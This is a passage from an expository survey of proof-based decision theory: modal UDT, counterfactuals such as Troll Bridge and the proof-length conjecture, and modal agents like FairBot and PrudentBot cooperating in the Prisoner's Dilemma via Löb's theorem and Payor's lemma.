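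| Level | Does PA+100 prove that the agent takes action 2? | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | yes | 1 | 10 |
| 101 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 102 and above | no | 2 | 5 |

At levels 0 to 100 the predictor's box is true because PA+100 has no lower levels to check. Action 1 therefore yields 10 at these levels, and the agent's first search keeps succeeding. The search doesn't fail until level 102, because action 1 first yields 0 at level 101. PA+100 doesn't prove that the agent takes action 2, since the agent doesn't take it at every level from 100 on.

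PA+102 does prove that this agent takes action 2. But if the predictor used PA+102, that would change the world the agent faces, and the agent would not settle on action 2 until level 104. Whichever system of this kind the predictor uses, the agent's behaviour depends on it, and proving what the agent does takes a system two levels higher.

The agent does as well as it could in that world, even though the predictor fails. Swapping the 10 and the 0 refutes the second part of the conjecture. Action 1 now gives 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 10 otherwise, while action 2 still gives 5. An agent that always takes action 1 receives 10. To prove that action 1 gives 10, escalating modal UDT would have to prove that PA+100 will not wrongly prove that the agent takes action 2. This would require proving that PA+100 is consistent, which the agent's first search cannot do because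 it uses only PA. The search fails, so the agent again takes action 2 and receives 5.

This time the predictor is right. The agent alternates between the actions at the first few levels and takes action 2 from level 3 on, so PA+100 proves that it takes action 2. The agent gets less than 10 because it can't prove that PA+100, the predictor's theory, is consistent. Modal UDT that used PA+101 from the start could prove this. It would then prove that action 1 yields 10, and receive 10.

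No such change to the agent fixes the problem in the world where the predictor fails. For that, the post suggests giving the predictor PA plus all true Π₁ statements, as in LaVictoire's version with second-level oracles. The predictor can then determine which of the agent's searches fail, so it always predicts the agent correctly. The agent also needs axioms strong enough to prove that the predictor is sound. ZFC is strong enough, and in the world with the 10 and the 0 swapped, an agent using it would prove that action 1 yields 10 and take it.

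## Do these agents ask the right "what if"?

The optimality theorem compares modal UDT with other programs put in its place. A different question is whether modal UDT itself would have done better by acting otherwise. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein says this is the question we seem to care about. Fallenstein, Easwaran and their colleagues had discussed both questions, but started with the comparison between programs because it looked easier.

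The two questions have different answers in an evil problem, which gives the best outcome to any agent that acts differently from a chosen victim. Another agent can easily do better than the victim. But if the victim had acted differently, the action it had to differ from would have changed too, and it would still have received the second-best outcome, so by this standard it makes no mistake.

Fallenstein calls a counterfactual first-person if an agent considers it while deciding what to do ("what if I took both boxes?"), and third-person if someone considers it while judging another agent ("what if it had taken both?"). Modal UDT uses first-person counterfactuals to choose, but proving that it chooses well requires third-person ones.

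### The agent that always chooses Low

An obvious way to judge other agents is to run modal UDT's search on their behalf. Soares's *A different angle on UDT* describes a procedure that takes a description of any world and any agent, and returns the first action for which the search succeeds. If the agent is proof-based UDT, the procedure repeats the agent's own search.

For other agents, the search can go badly wrong. In an example that Soares and Fallenstein also use, an agent can choose High, Med or Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, but it is a one-line program that always chooses Low. PA proves that it does not choose Med, so PA also proves "if it chooses Med, the payoff is 3". If the search tests Med before High, it returns Med as the best available action. If it tests High first, it returns High, but only by luck.

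The procedure works on proof-based UDT because PA usually cannot prove what that agent does. This reason no longer holds if the judge uses stronger axioms. For example, PA+2 proves that modal UDT over PA takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A judge using PA+2 could therefore prove that taking both boxes would pay $1,001,000, and would recommend taking both. Soares makes the same point about a judge that uses ZFC.

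Soares wanted a theory that picks High for the constant agent, but was not convinced that the question has a definite answer. A reply to the post describes a world containing a second program identical to the agent. Supposing that "the program that returns Low" returns High could then mean changing the agent, the other program or both, and each reading gives a different result. According to the reply, the dispute about cooperating with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma also depends on whether people think one copy's move "could" change without the other's.

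### A definition that can fail openly

Fallenstein's definition gives no answer in such cases. It says that action i *leads to* outcome j if

- PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and
- PA does not prove ¬Aᵢ.

In terms of levels, the agent must take action i at one or more levels, and outcome j must occur at every level where the agent takes i. If PA proves that the agent does not take i, there are "not enough counterfactuals", because there is no level where it takes i. If the agent takes i at several levels with different outcomes, the counterfactuals are "ambiguous".

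The constant agent never chooses High or Med at any level, so neither action leads to any outcome. Fallenstein thinks this is reasonable. Written as formulas, the constant agent is ⊥, ⊥, ⊤, and a world that contains it might be ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤). Nothing in that formula shows which symbols stand for the agent.

For modal UDT, the definition often gives an answer. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. But when the predictor instead searches for a proof in PA, and the agent tests taking one box first, both actions are ambiguous.

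If every action leads to some outcome, modal UDT takes an action that leads to the best of those outcomes. Suppose j is the best and action i leads to it. The search stops at the pair (j, i) at the latest. It cannot stop at a better outcome, because some action would then lead to that outcome, and j would not be the best. Fallenstein calls this result rather trivial, since it follows almost directly from how modal UDT searches. The value of this result depends on whether "leads to" agrees with what would really happen.

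### An action that pays unless the agent provably avoids it

Fallenstein went on to find a problem in which it does not agree. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 0 if PA proves "A() ≠ 1" else 10
    return 5
```

From best to worst, the outcomes are:

- U₁, the agent receives 10: U₁ ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁
- U₂, the agent receives 5: U₂ ↔ A₂
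- U₃, the agent receives 0: U₃ ↔ A₁ ∧ □¬A₁

No agent can receive 0, because PA is sound and the agent would have to take an action that PA had proved it wouldn't take. Any agent that takes action 1 therefore receives 10. Modal UDT over PA takes action 2. In this table, the agents test action 1 before action 2 for each outcome, and the second column is the same for both agents.

| Level | Does PA prove A() ≠ 1? | Modal UDT over PA | Modal UDT over PA+1 |
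|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | action 1, receives 0 | action 1, receives 0 |
| 1 and above | no | action 2, receives 5 | action 1, receives 10 |

At level 0 every boxed formula is true. The agent's first test therefore succeeds and it takes action 1, but the boxed formula in the world program is also true, so the agent receives 0. Because of this level, PA cannot prove that action 1 yields 10. The agent over PA takes action 1 at no other level, so PA proves that action 1 yields 0.

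Fallenstein's own proof uses Löb's theorem. The aim is to show that PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁, which implies that action 1 yields 0.

1. Suppose PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁. Then PA proves that action 1 pays 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. Its search would have stopped at the easy proof that action 2 pays 5, so it must have found an earlier proof that action 1 pays 10 or 5.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for action 1, and therefore proves ¬A₁.
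4. So if A₁ → □¬A₁ is provable, it is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves A₁ → □¬A₁.

Changing the search order does not help. If the agent tests action 2 first, it takes action 1 only at level 1. At that level PA "proves" that the agent doesn't take action 1, because it took action 2 at level 0. The agent therefore receives 0 again and ends up with action 2.

Modal UDT over PA+1 solves this instance, as the table shows, but it receives only 5 if the world program checks for proofs in PA+1 instead. The same construction works against every PA+n. The optimality theorem does not apply, because the problem is not provably extensional. For example, an agent that takes action 1 at every level receives 10 at level 1, while an agent that takes action 1 only from level 1 on receives 0 there, even though both take the same action at that level.

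Evil problems had already shown that each version of modal UDT fails somewhere. Fallenstein was more worried that the new definition gives no sign of trouble here. Under it, action 1 leads to 0 and action 2 leads to 5, so the agent appears to have made the better choice. Modal UDT over PA can also do badly in a world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, but there the consequences of action 1 are ambiguous, so nobody would expect the agent's choice to be optimal.

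### Judging by the length of proofs

At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed using proof length to recognise genuine counterfactuals. Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. In Newcomb's problem, for example, "if A takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty" has a short proof, while a proof that the box would be full is usually long because it has to trace A's whole search.

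Garrabrant left both "much shorter" and "legitimate" undefined, since defining "legitimate" would already solve many open problems in decision theory. Most participants thought the conjecture must be false. They called it the "Trolljecture" after trying many times to find a good counterexample.

Sam Eisenstat found one, and gives a simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The world is the earlier bet on the consistency of PA. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 pays 5. The agent makes a single test:

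```
def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

PA proves that action 1 would pay 0. To see this, add to PA the assumption that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0, and reason in the enlarged system:

1. PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would have paid 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10.
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, and so can prove that the agent takes action 1.
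4. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10. As it is consistent, it does not also prove A() = 1 → U() = 0.
5. So adding the assumption to PA produces no contradiction.

Step 5 states that the enlarged system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the assumption, which means it proves A() = 1 → U() = 0.

PA does not prove the opposite, A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0, because at level 0 the agent takes action 1 and receives 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. But PA is consistent, and intuitively the agent would have received 10. Eisenstat adds that even someone unsure about this should be surprised by a theory that gives 0 with certainty.

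The comparison might seem unfair when one of the two statements has no proof at all, so Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of length n. PA can then prove A() = 1 → U() = 10 by running the agent and showing that it takes action 2. Any proof of this statement must be longer than n, because the agent would have acted on a shorter one. The argument that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only in proportion to log n.

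*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the idea by adding the facts one wants to hold fixed, such as the consistency of PA, to the supposition. The resulting axioms S may be inconsistent, so that they prove everything, but some proofs are still shorter than others. If d(φ) is the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, the post gives φ the value

d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

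For example, if the proof of φ has 100 symbols and the proof of ¬φ has 9,900, the value of φ is 0.99. In Eisenstat's problem, a payoff of 10 follows from "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1" in a couple of lines, whereas deriving a payoff of 0 requires proving Gödel's second theorem. The value of "U() = 10" should therefore be close to 1, as intuition suggests.

Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a version of this proposal that holds fixed the soundness of PA. Let X be an arithmetical statement that is very hard to prove or refute. Action a pays 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false, and action b pays 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short PA proof that a pays 10. It finds none, so it takes b. Suppose instead that it takes a. Then, given its code, there must be a short PA proof that a pays 10, and because PA is sound, a does pay 10. This argument is short and works even if X is false,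 in which case a would have paid 0. The post now carries a note that the revised conjecture also fails. *Counterfactual Induction* later used proof-length counterfactuals in a method for assigning probability-like values to mathematical statements.

### Reasoning backwards from the action

Eisenstat traces the first counterexample to step 2, the inference from the agent's action to the success of its proof search. This inference is valid, but it runs from an effect back to its cause. Causal decision theory rules out such inferences by cutting the action off from its causes, but Eisenstat knew of no good way to make an equivalent cut for logical facts.

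Fallenstein's example has the same source, which is easiest to see using models. A model of PA is a structure in which all the axioms of PA hold, and PA proves exactly the statements that are true in every model. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Others also contain infinitely large "numbers", and in some of these a "number" codes a proof of a contradiction. The levels record what the agent does in such models. When modal UDT evaluates an action it does not take, it can only consult models in which it does take that action. In Fallenstein's and Eisenstat's examples, those are the models in which PA is "inconsistent". The agent takes action 1 there because every search succeeds, much as an agent with the chicken rule would take an action if it found a proof that it would not take it.

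Modal UDT's reasoning in Newcomb's problem also relies on strange models. The agent takes both boxes only at level 1, where PA "proves" its own inconsistency. Relying on that level does no harm here, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 whatever PA proves. Fallenstein and Eisenstat, by contrast, chose worlds in which the payoff changes in exactly the models the agent has to consult.

A commenter on Eisenstat's example tentatively suggested that the agent could consistently think of its free choice as causing PA to be inconsistent. Eisenstat considered whether counterfactuals might depend on what the reasoner knows, since PA cannot prove that it is consistent. But in that case PA should prove nothing definite about action 1, and instead it proves something definite and wrong.

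*Troll Bridge* retells the example as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, defined here as PA being inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 0 and being blown up −10. The agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays put. *Troll Bridge* accepts this decision, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that the bridge is safe, but objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode.

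Some readers found even that certainty sensible, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that PA is consistent, which PA can prove only if it is inconsistent. The reply to them compares the agent to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but thinks that only bad players sacrifice their queens and that a bad player would bungle the rest. Another commenter thought the agent's conditional was right only for a spectator. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent should consider only what its crossing would cause.

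*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) suggests treating counterfactuals as subjective judgements, like probabilities, with a few rules to keep them coherent. The basic rule is that a claim about what would happen if the agent crossed must come true if the agent does cross. An agent could then prove that crossing leads to an explosion and still expect crossing to go well. This blocks the argument from Löb's theorem, which depends on the agent not crossing once it has such a proof. The agent crosses, the bridge holds, and no such proof exists. But the post argues that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its ordinary conditional ones can be led into a series of bets that is sure to lose money. These expectations should therefore agree in real situations, though not necessarily in hypothetical ones, but the post does not give a finished theory that achieves this.

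### Does the supposition have to be impossible?

A defender of proof search can reply that it was never meant to judge other agents. Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, describes the goal as finding the "correct" decision, however much reasoning that takes. To do this, an agent needs conditionals about its own actions, and needs them only until it has chosen. Soares and Fallenstein agree that proof search works in the important case where the agent being evaluated is proof-based UDT itself. They still find its failures with other algorithms troubling, and doubt that implications from "A() = a" are the right way to formalise what would happen if an agent took a given action.

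This reply works for the agent that always chooses Low, but not for Fallenstein's and Eisenstat's examples, where the agent is reasoning about its own action. In those examples, the agent's choice is easier to defend than its reasoning, because PA cannot prove that action 1 yields 10. An agent that acts only on proofs would therefore take the safe 5 even if it had reached no conclusion about action 1.

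An agent using functional decision theory supposes that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. It could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option", which is an ordinary possibility, since such agents could exist.

Schwarz also doubts that anyone has a good account of impossible suppositions. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept that if the false assumption were true, everything that follows from it would be true too, including contradictions. If the agent's supposition worked like that, every option would have every consequence. It is also unclear what else should stay fixed, since changing a theory's verdict on one problem might require changing its verdicts on others. Schwarz thinks that distinguishing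 truth from provability won't help. Modal UDT, however, depends on this distinction, because it avoids explosion when PA cannot refute the false supposition. The two counterexamples show that PA can still derive false statements about arithmetic from such a supposition.

Schwarz's alternative gives the intuitive answer in both cases, since an agent that takes action 1 receives 10. But it again compares the agent with a different one, which causes a problem when the world contains copies. If Newcomb's predictor runs B, the differently written equivalent of A, then replacing A with another agent leaves B unchanged, which favours taking both boxes. Recommending one box requires changing B too, so the method needs a rule for which other programs change along with the agent. A commenter on the revised conjecture thought that handling such related algorithms required some backward reasoning from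 an action to the mathematical facts behind it. Proof-based agents use PA to connect A's action to B's, and in Eisenstat's problem the same kind of reasoning takes them from an action to the inconsistency of PA.

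## How do modal agents play against each other?

An agent that faces its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates because both moves are outputs of one program. Barasz and colleagues asked whether two different programs could also cooperate if each could read the other's source code before making its single move. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent gets 0.

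A program could run its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, the two call each other forever. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee avoided this problem in the 1980s. Their program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but two CliqueBots that differ in a single irrelevant character defect against each other. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable programs, but has to work out beforehand which ones belong on it.

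The program can determine this by proof search. X(Y) means "X cooperates with Y". The table gives the condition under which each of four modal agents cooperates with an opponent X.

| Agent | Formula | Cooperates if |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot (CB) | ⊤ | always |
| DefectBot (DB) | ⊥ | never |
| FairBot (FB) | □X(FB) | PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot |
| PrudentBot (PB) | □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)) | PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot |

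Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot are both unexploitable, because they cooperate only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with them, and PA is sound.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev was the first to show. This is not obvious, because mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation, in which each cooperates because the other does. Let A be the statement that the first of two differently written FairBots cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

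1. □A → B and □B → A. These follow from the two programs.
2. □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B. A proof that both cooperate contains a proof for each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B. This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

A similar argument failed for players that compare payoffs, because their choice follows only if PA is consistent. Line 3 needs no such assumption, because FairBot cooperates whenever a proof exists, without comparing payoffs. The result also depends on what the players search for. If both defected on finding a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperated, the same four-line argument would show that both defect.

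For a FairBot that plays an exact copy of itself, Arbital's *Modal combat* derives cooperation directly from the equation p ↔ □p, whose fixed point is ⊤. The longer proof shows FairBot's advantage over CliqueBot because it never uses the fact that the two programs are alike. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do FairBots that search different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that some shared system, such as PA, proves. The two systems may even contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that uses PA+1. The first is exploitable because its system is unsound. An opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent would get 3 against it. Critch (2016) calls the older tests for equal programs "a fragile condition" and proves that cooperation by Löb's theorem also works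 for programs with limited resources.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents two FairBots as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by replacing its FairBot while the other player keeps theirs. A replacement that defects against the other FairBot makes it defect too, and gets 1 instead of 2. A replacement that cooperates gets 2 at most. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds that some pairs, such as FairBot with PrudentBot, are also stable when the players can change their programs together, while the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no pair of strategies that is stable in this way.

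### PrudentBot's moves

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets it 2 when defecting would have got it 3. Barasz and colleagues argue against excusing this as generosity. They say the excuse is tempting because we imagine a person on the other side, but many things in the world that behave like a CooperateBot are not people. Their example is someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could have mutated and put its host in hospital but did not, and nobody thinks the host should spread it in return.

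PrudentBot's second test detects such opponents by checking whether they would defect against DefectBot. At each of the levels introduced earlier, the first test succeeds if the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot at every lower level. The second succeeds if the opponent defects against DefectBot at every lower level except level 0, which the axiom ¬□⊥ excludes.

| Level | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot |
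|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 2 and above | defects | defects | cooperates |

CooperateBot always passes PrudentBot's first test. It also passes the second at levels 0 and 1, where there is nothing to check. From level 2 on, the second test covers level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot fails and PrudentBot defects.

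DefectBot passes the first test only at level 0, where every box is true.

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at level 0, so it always passes the second test. Only the first test matters, so each player cooperates at a level if the other cooperates at every lower level. Both cooperate at level 0, so by induction they cooperate at every level, and PA proves that they cooperate.

PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot from level 1 on, so it passes its own second test, and two PrudentBots cooperate just as two FairBots do. The second test uses PA+1 because a test using PA alone would include level 0, where PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot, and two PrudentBots would then defect against each other.

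PrudentBot could cooperate with more opponents at no risk if its second test used a system stronger than PA+1. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) describes one such opponent, an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. But it cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot, and the standard PrudentBot therefore defects against it. Using PA+2 in the second test would be enough for PrudentBot to cooperate with it.

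To win FairBot's cooperation and still take advantage of CooperateBot, a modal agent such as PrudentBot must test how its opponent plays against some third agent. Suppose a modal agent X tests only how its opponent plays against X itself, and suppose FairBot cooperates with X. Then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. X's tests then give the same results for FairBot as for CooperateBot, so PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot too, and X cannot take advantage of it.

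### No best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but Barasz and colleagues found no satisfactory sense in which any modal agent is best. For every program X, there could be an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X, so no program does best against all opponents. The problem remains if we consider only modal agents, because whenever two of them play differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. Like an evil decision problem, it penalises agents for playing well in a different situation, in this case against DefectBot.

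JustBot shows that some opportunities are out of reach for every modal agent. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, whatever X does to JustBot. A program that recognised FairBot's exact code, cooperated with it and defected against everyone else would get 3 from JustBot. But PA proves that JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent, and a modal agent treats any two such opponents alike. (CliqueBot does not, which is why it is not a modal agent.)

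The last obstacle is that a modal agent can start defecting against an opponent too early. Version K of WaitFairBot defects at levels 0 to K. At each later level, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with it at every level from K to the one just before. If a modal agent defects against DefectBot from level n on, and K is at least n, then the agent also defects against WaitFairBot at level K, because WaitFairBot has played like DefectBot up to that point. WaitFairBot then defects at every later level. A FairBot that searches PA+(K+1) would get WaitFairBot to cooperate, but it would fail against a version with a larger K. As with the optimality theorem for modal UDT, no single PA+m is strong enough for every case.

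Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot or a JustBot by chance, and suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against opponents that are likely to arise. They did not find a precise definition of "likely to arise".

### Modal UDT as a player

FairBot and PrudentBot are fixed strategies for one game. Their formulas contain no payoffs, so two FairBots would still cooperate even if mutual cooperation became the worst outcome for both. Modal UDT is a general rule that derives its move from a ranking of outcomes. Applying it to the Prisoner's Dilemma means treating the opponent as part of the universe program and ranking the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0.

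Modal UDT defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot, which is the best reply to each. It does badly against FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that modal UDT cooperates. This match is Newcomb's problem with both the agent and the predictor using PA, and cooperating corresponds to taking one box, so the earlier results carry over. If modal UDT tests cooperation first, it proves nothing useful and takes its default action. If it tests defection first, it cooperates. FairBot defects in both cases, so modal UDT gets at most 1, while PrudentBot and even CooperateBot get 2 against FairBot.

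Stronger axioms or a different search order cannot fix this. Modal UDT does not consult third parties, and it defects against CooperateBot, so the theorem about third parties implies that FairBot will not cooperate with it.

Two modal UDT players with the same ranking, axioms and search order cooperate, because PA proves that they make the same move. Abram Demski observes in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that such cooperation is very sensitive to the strength of each player's proof system, although the choice between two trustworthy systems intuitively should not matter much. A small calculation confirms this sensitivity for the match below, in which both players test cooperation first and defect by default, but one searches for proofs in PA and the other in PA+1.

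| Level | Player using PA | Player using PA+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | defects |
| 3 | cooperates | defects |
| 4 and above | defects (default) | cooperates |

When one player uses PA and the other uses PA+1, the PA player gets 3 and the PA+1 player gets 0. From level 4 on, the PA player can prove no payoff for either action, so it defects by default. The PA+1 player can prove that cooperating yields 0, because the PA player defects at every level checked where the PA+1 player cooperates. It can't prove a payoff for defecting, because defecting yielded 1 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, so it acts on its only proof and cooperates. Cooperation also fails if both players use PA but only one tests cooperation first, in which case both end up taking their default actions.

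The optimality theorem does not cover these matches because FairBot's reply depends on what PA can prove about the agent, so two agents that both cooperate can get different replies. No similar theorem could cover all such games, because every modal decision theory fails in at least one of the two worlds that LaVictoire and Herreshoff describe, and the first of those worlds rewards the agent by the same rule FairBot uses.

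The right goal for a fixed strategy is less clear in other games. Barasz and colleagues note that programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, but do not determine which outcome the players should reach.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Andrew Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) introduced a shorter route to cooperation, based on a lemma by James Payor. Writing ⊢ for "PA proves", the lemma is:

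If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it will cooperate if it proves that it will. The lemma's condition is that the group cooperates if it can prove itself trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If PA proves x, it also proves what follows from x by line 1.
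3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the lemma's condition.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). PA can check the proof of line 4.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem would give x directly from line 4, but proving that theorem requires an extra self-referential sentence, like the one in the Santa Claus joke. Payor's lemma can be proved without such a sentence because the condition already provides a second way to get from provability to x.

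Critch applies the lemma to three agents that may use different extensions of PA. Let E mean that all three cooperate, and let □X now mean that all three systems prove X. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. If all three systems prove it, then all three agents cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. The lemma then gives E. By Critch's count, an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem takes about three times as many lines.

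For two players, Payor's rule is that A cooperates if PA proves □A → B, which means that B cooperates if A provably does. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) describes this rule in terms of betrayal. A player betrays its opponent if it defects even though the opponent provably cooperates, and a fair player cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will not betray it. Suppose both players are fair. If A provably cooperates, then A provably does not betray B, so B cooperates. B therefore never betrays A. PA can prove this from B's code, so A cooperates, and by symmetry so does B.

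This is easier to follow than the Löbian argument, but *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that Payor's rule and FairBot's are equivalent in provability logic. One can derive FairBot's rule from Payor's using only PA's ability to check its own proofs, while the reverse derivation needs Löb's theorem. Within PA, then, the lemma makes cooperation easier to prove but does not make any new pair of players cooperate.

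*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) measures the difference in another way, by how deep in the possible worlds of provability logic a contradiction appears. It appears two worlds deep with Payor's rule and four deep with FairBot's. The paper's discussion also describes a failed attempt to build a prudent player on the same lines, one that cooperates if PA proves both □A → B and □¬A → ¬B. At level 0 PA proves everything, including A and ¬A, so B would have to cooperate and defect at once. PA therefore never proves both conditions, and the player defects against everyone. Moving the search to PA+1 gets FairBot to cooperate, but the player then cooperates with CooperateBot too, which it can't avoid without consulting a third party.

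Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) gives several more designs. In one, the members of a group agree on a shared process X. Each member cooperates if PA proves that X activates, and X activates if PA proves that its activation would make everyone cooperate. X activates only because of a proof, so if it activates, PA can prove that it does, and everyone cooperates. PA can prove this implication from the code, so X does activate. Payor finds that a shared process simplifies the logic, but does not clearly prefer it to having all members do their own checking, because a group that relies on it can be manipulated if the checking is careless.

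While writing up these designs, Payor noticed that the process X yields a proof of Löb's theorem. Assume □A → A, and let X activate exactly when PA proves X → A. If X activates, PA proves both X and X → A, so it proves A, and A is true by assumption. PA has now proved X → A, so X activates and A follows. Payor had hoped to find something that Löb's theorem could not do, but conceded that the mechanism "really does echo" it.

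Payor's lemma may still be more useful outside PA. Löb's theorem fails when high probability replaces proof, and Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) proposed that the lemma could support cooperation in that setting. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) derived a version in one probabilistic logic, though its author later called the framing somewhat confused. Demski pointed out that Critch's agents, like FairBot, need a definition of cooperation before they start. He sketched a general decision procedure based on the lemma, but was unsure whether it was the right one.

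### Opponents that resist proof

All these players rely on proving something about the opponent's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) notes that this may be impossible if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament of programs in which many entrants used a cruder method. They searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you", and defected if they did not find it. Filan doubted that this made sense on reflection, but thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program with little computing power.

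Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot is a more principled alternative that goes back to running the opponent. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating anything, and every program above it in the chain copies that move. The program has to run its opponent but doesn't have to reason about its code. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that ε-grounded FairBots and proof-based FairBots cooperate with each other, and that a slightly modified PrudentBot cooperates with both.

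## What changes when the proof search is limited?

Most of the results so far give the agent a halting oracle, which no computer has. A real program has to stop searching eventually, as Slepnev's 2010 agent did once it had checked every text up to its length limit L. An alphabet of s symbols gives sᴸ texts of length L, so with 50 symbols, raising L by one multiplies the work by 50. A machine that checked a billion billion texts every second for ten billion years would finish the texts of 20 symbols but not those of 21. The direct proofs in Newcomb's problem are far longer than that, because "A() = 1" and "U() = 1,000,000" are shorthand for arithmetical statements about complete runs of the two programs.

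A limit on proof length can change what a program does even against DefectBot, which always defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. If k is 10, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof fits into ten characters. If k is a billion, it finds a proof and defects. They expect the proof to need no more than a billion characters in any reasonable proof language.

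FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. It needs only one such proof and doesn't have to search in alphabetical order, so two FairBots would finish in a fraction of a second if each happened to try such a proof first. The search order can't change their moves, which depend only on whether a proof exists within the limit.

A good search order is less helpful to an agent that compares payoffs. If the agent tries the best payoffs first, it can move on from $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem only after establishing that no proof of that payoff exists within the limit. This requires checking all sᴸ texts, whatever the search order.

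### Letting the agent set its own limit

Cost was not Slepnev's reason for giving up the limit. The complaint in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* was that the limit is a constant in the agent's code that nothing in the universe program determines. In March 2012 Slepnev tried to do without both the constant and the oracle. The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* has three steps:

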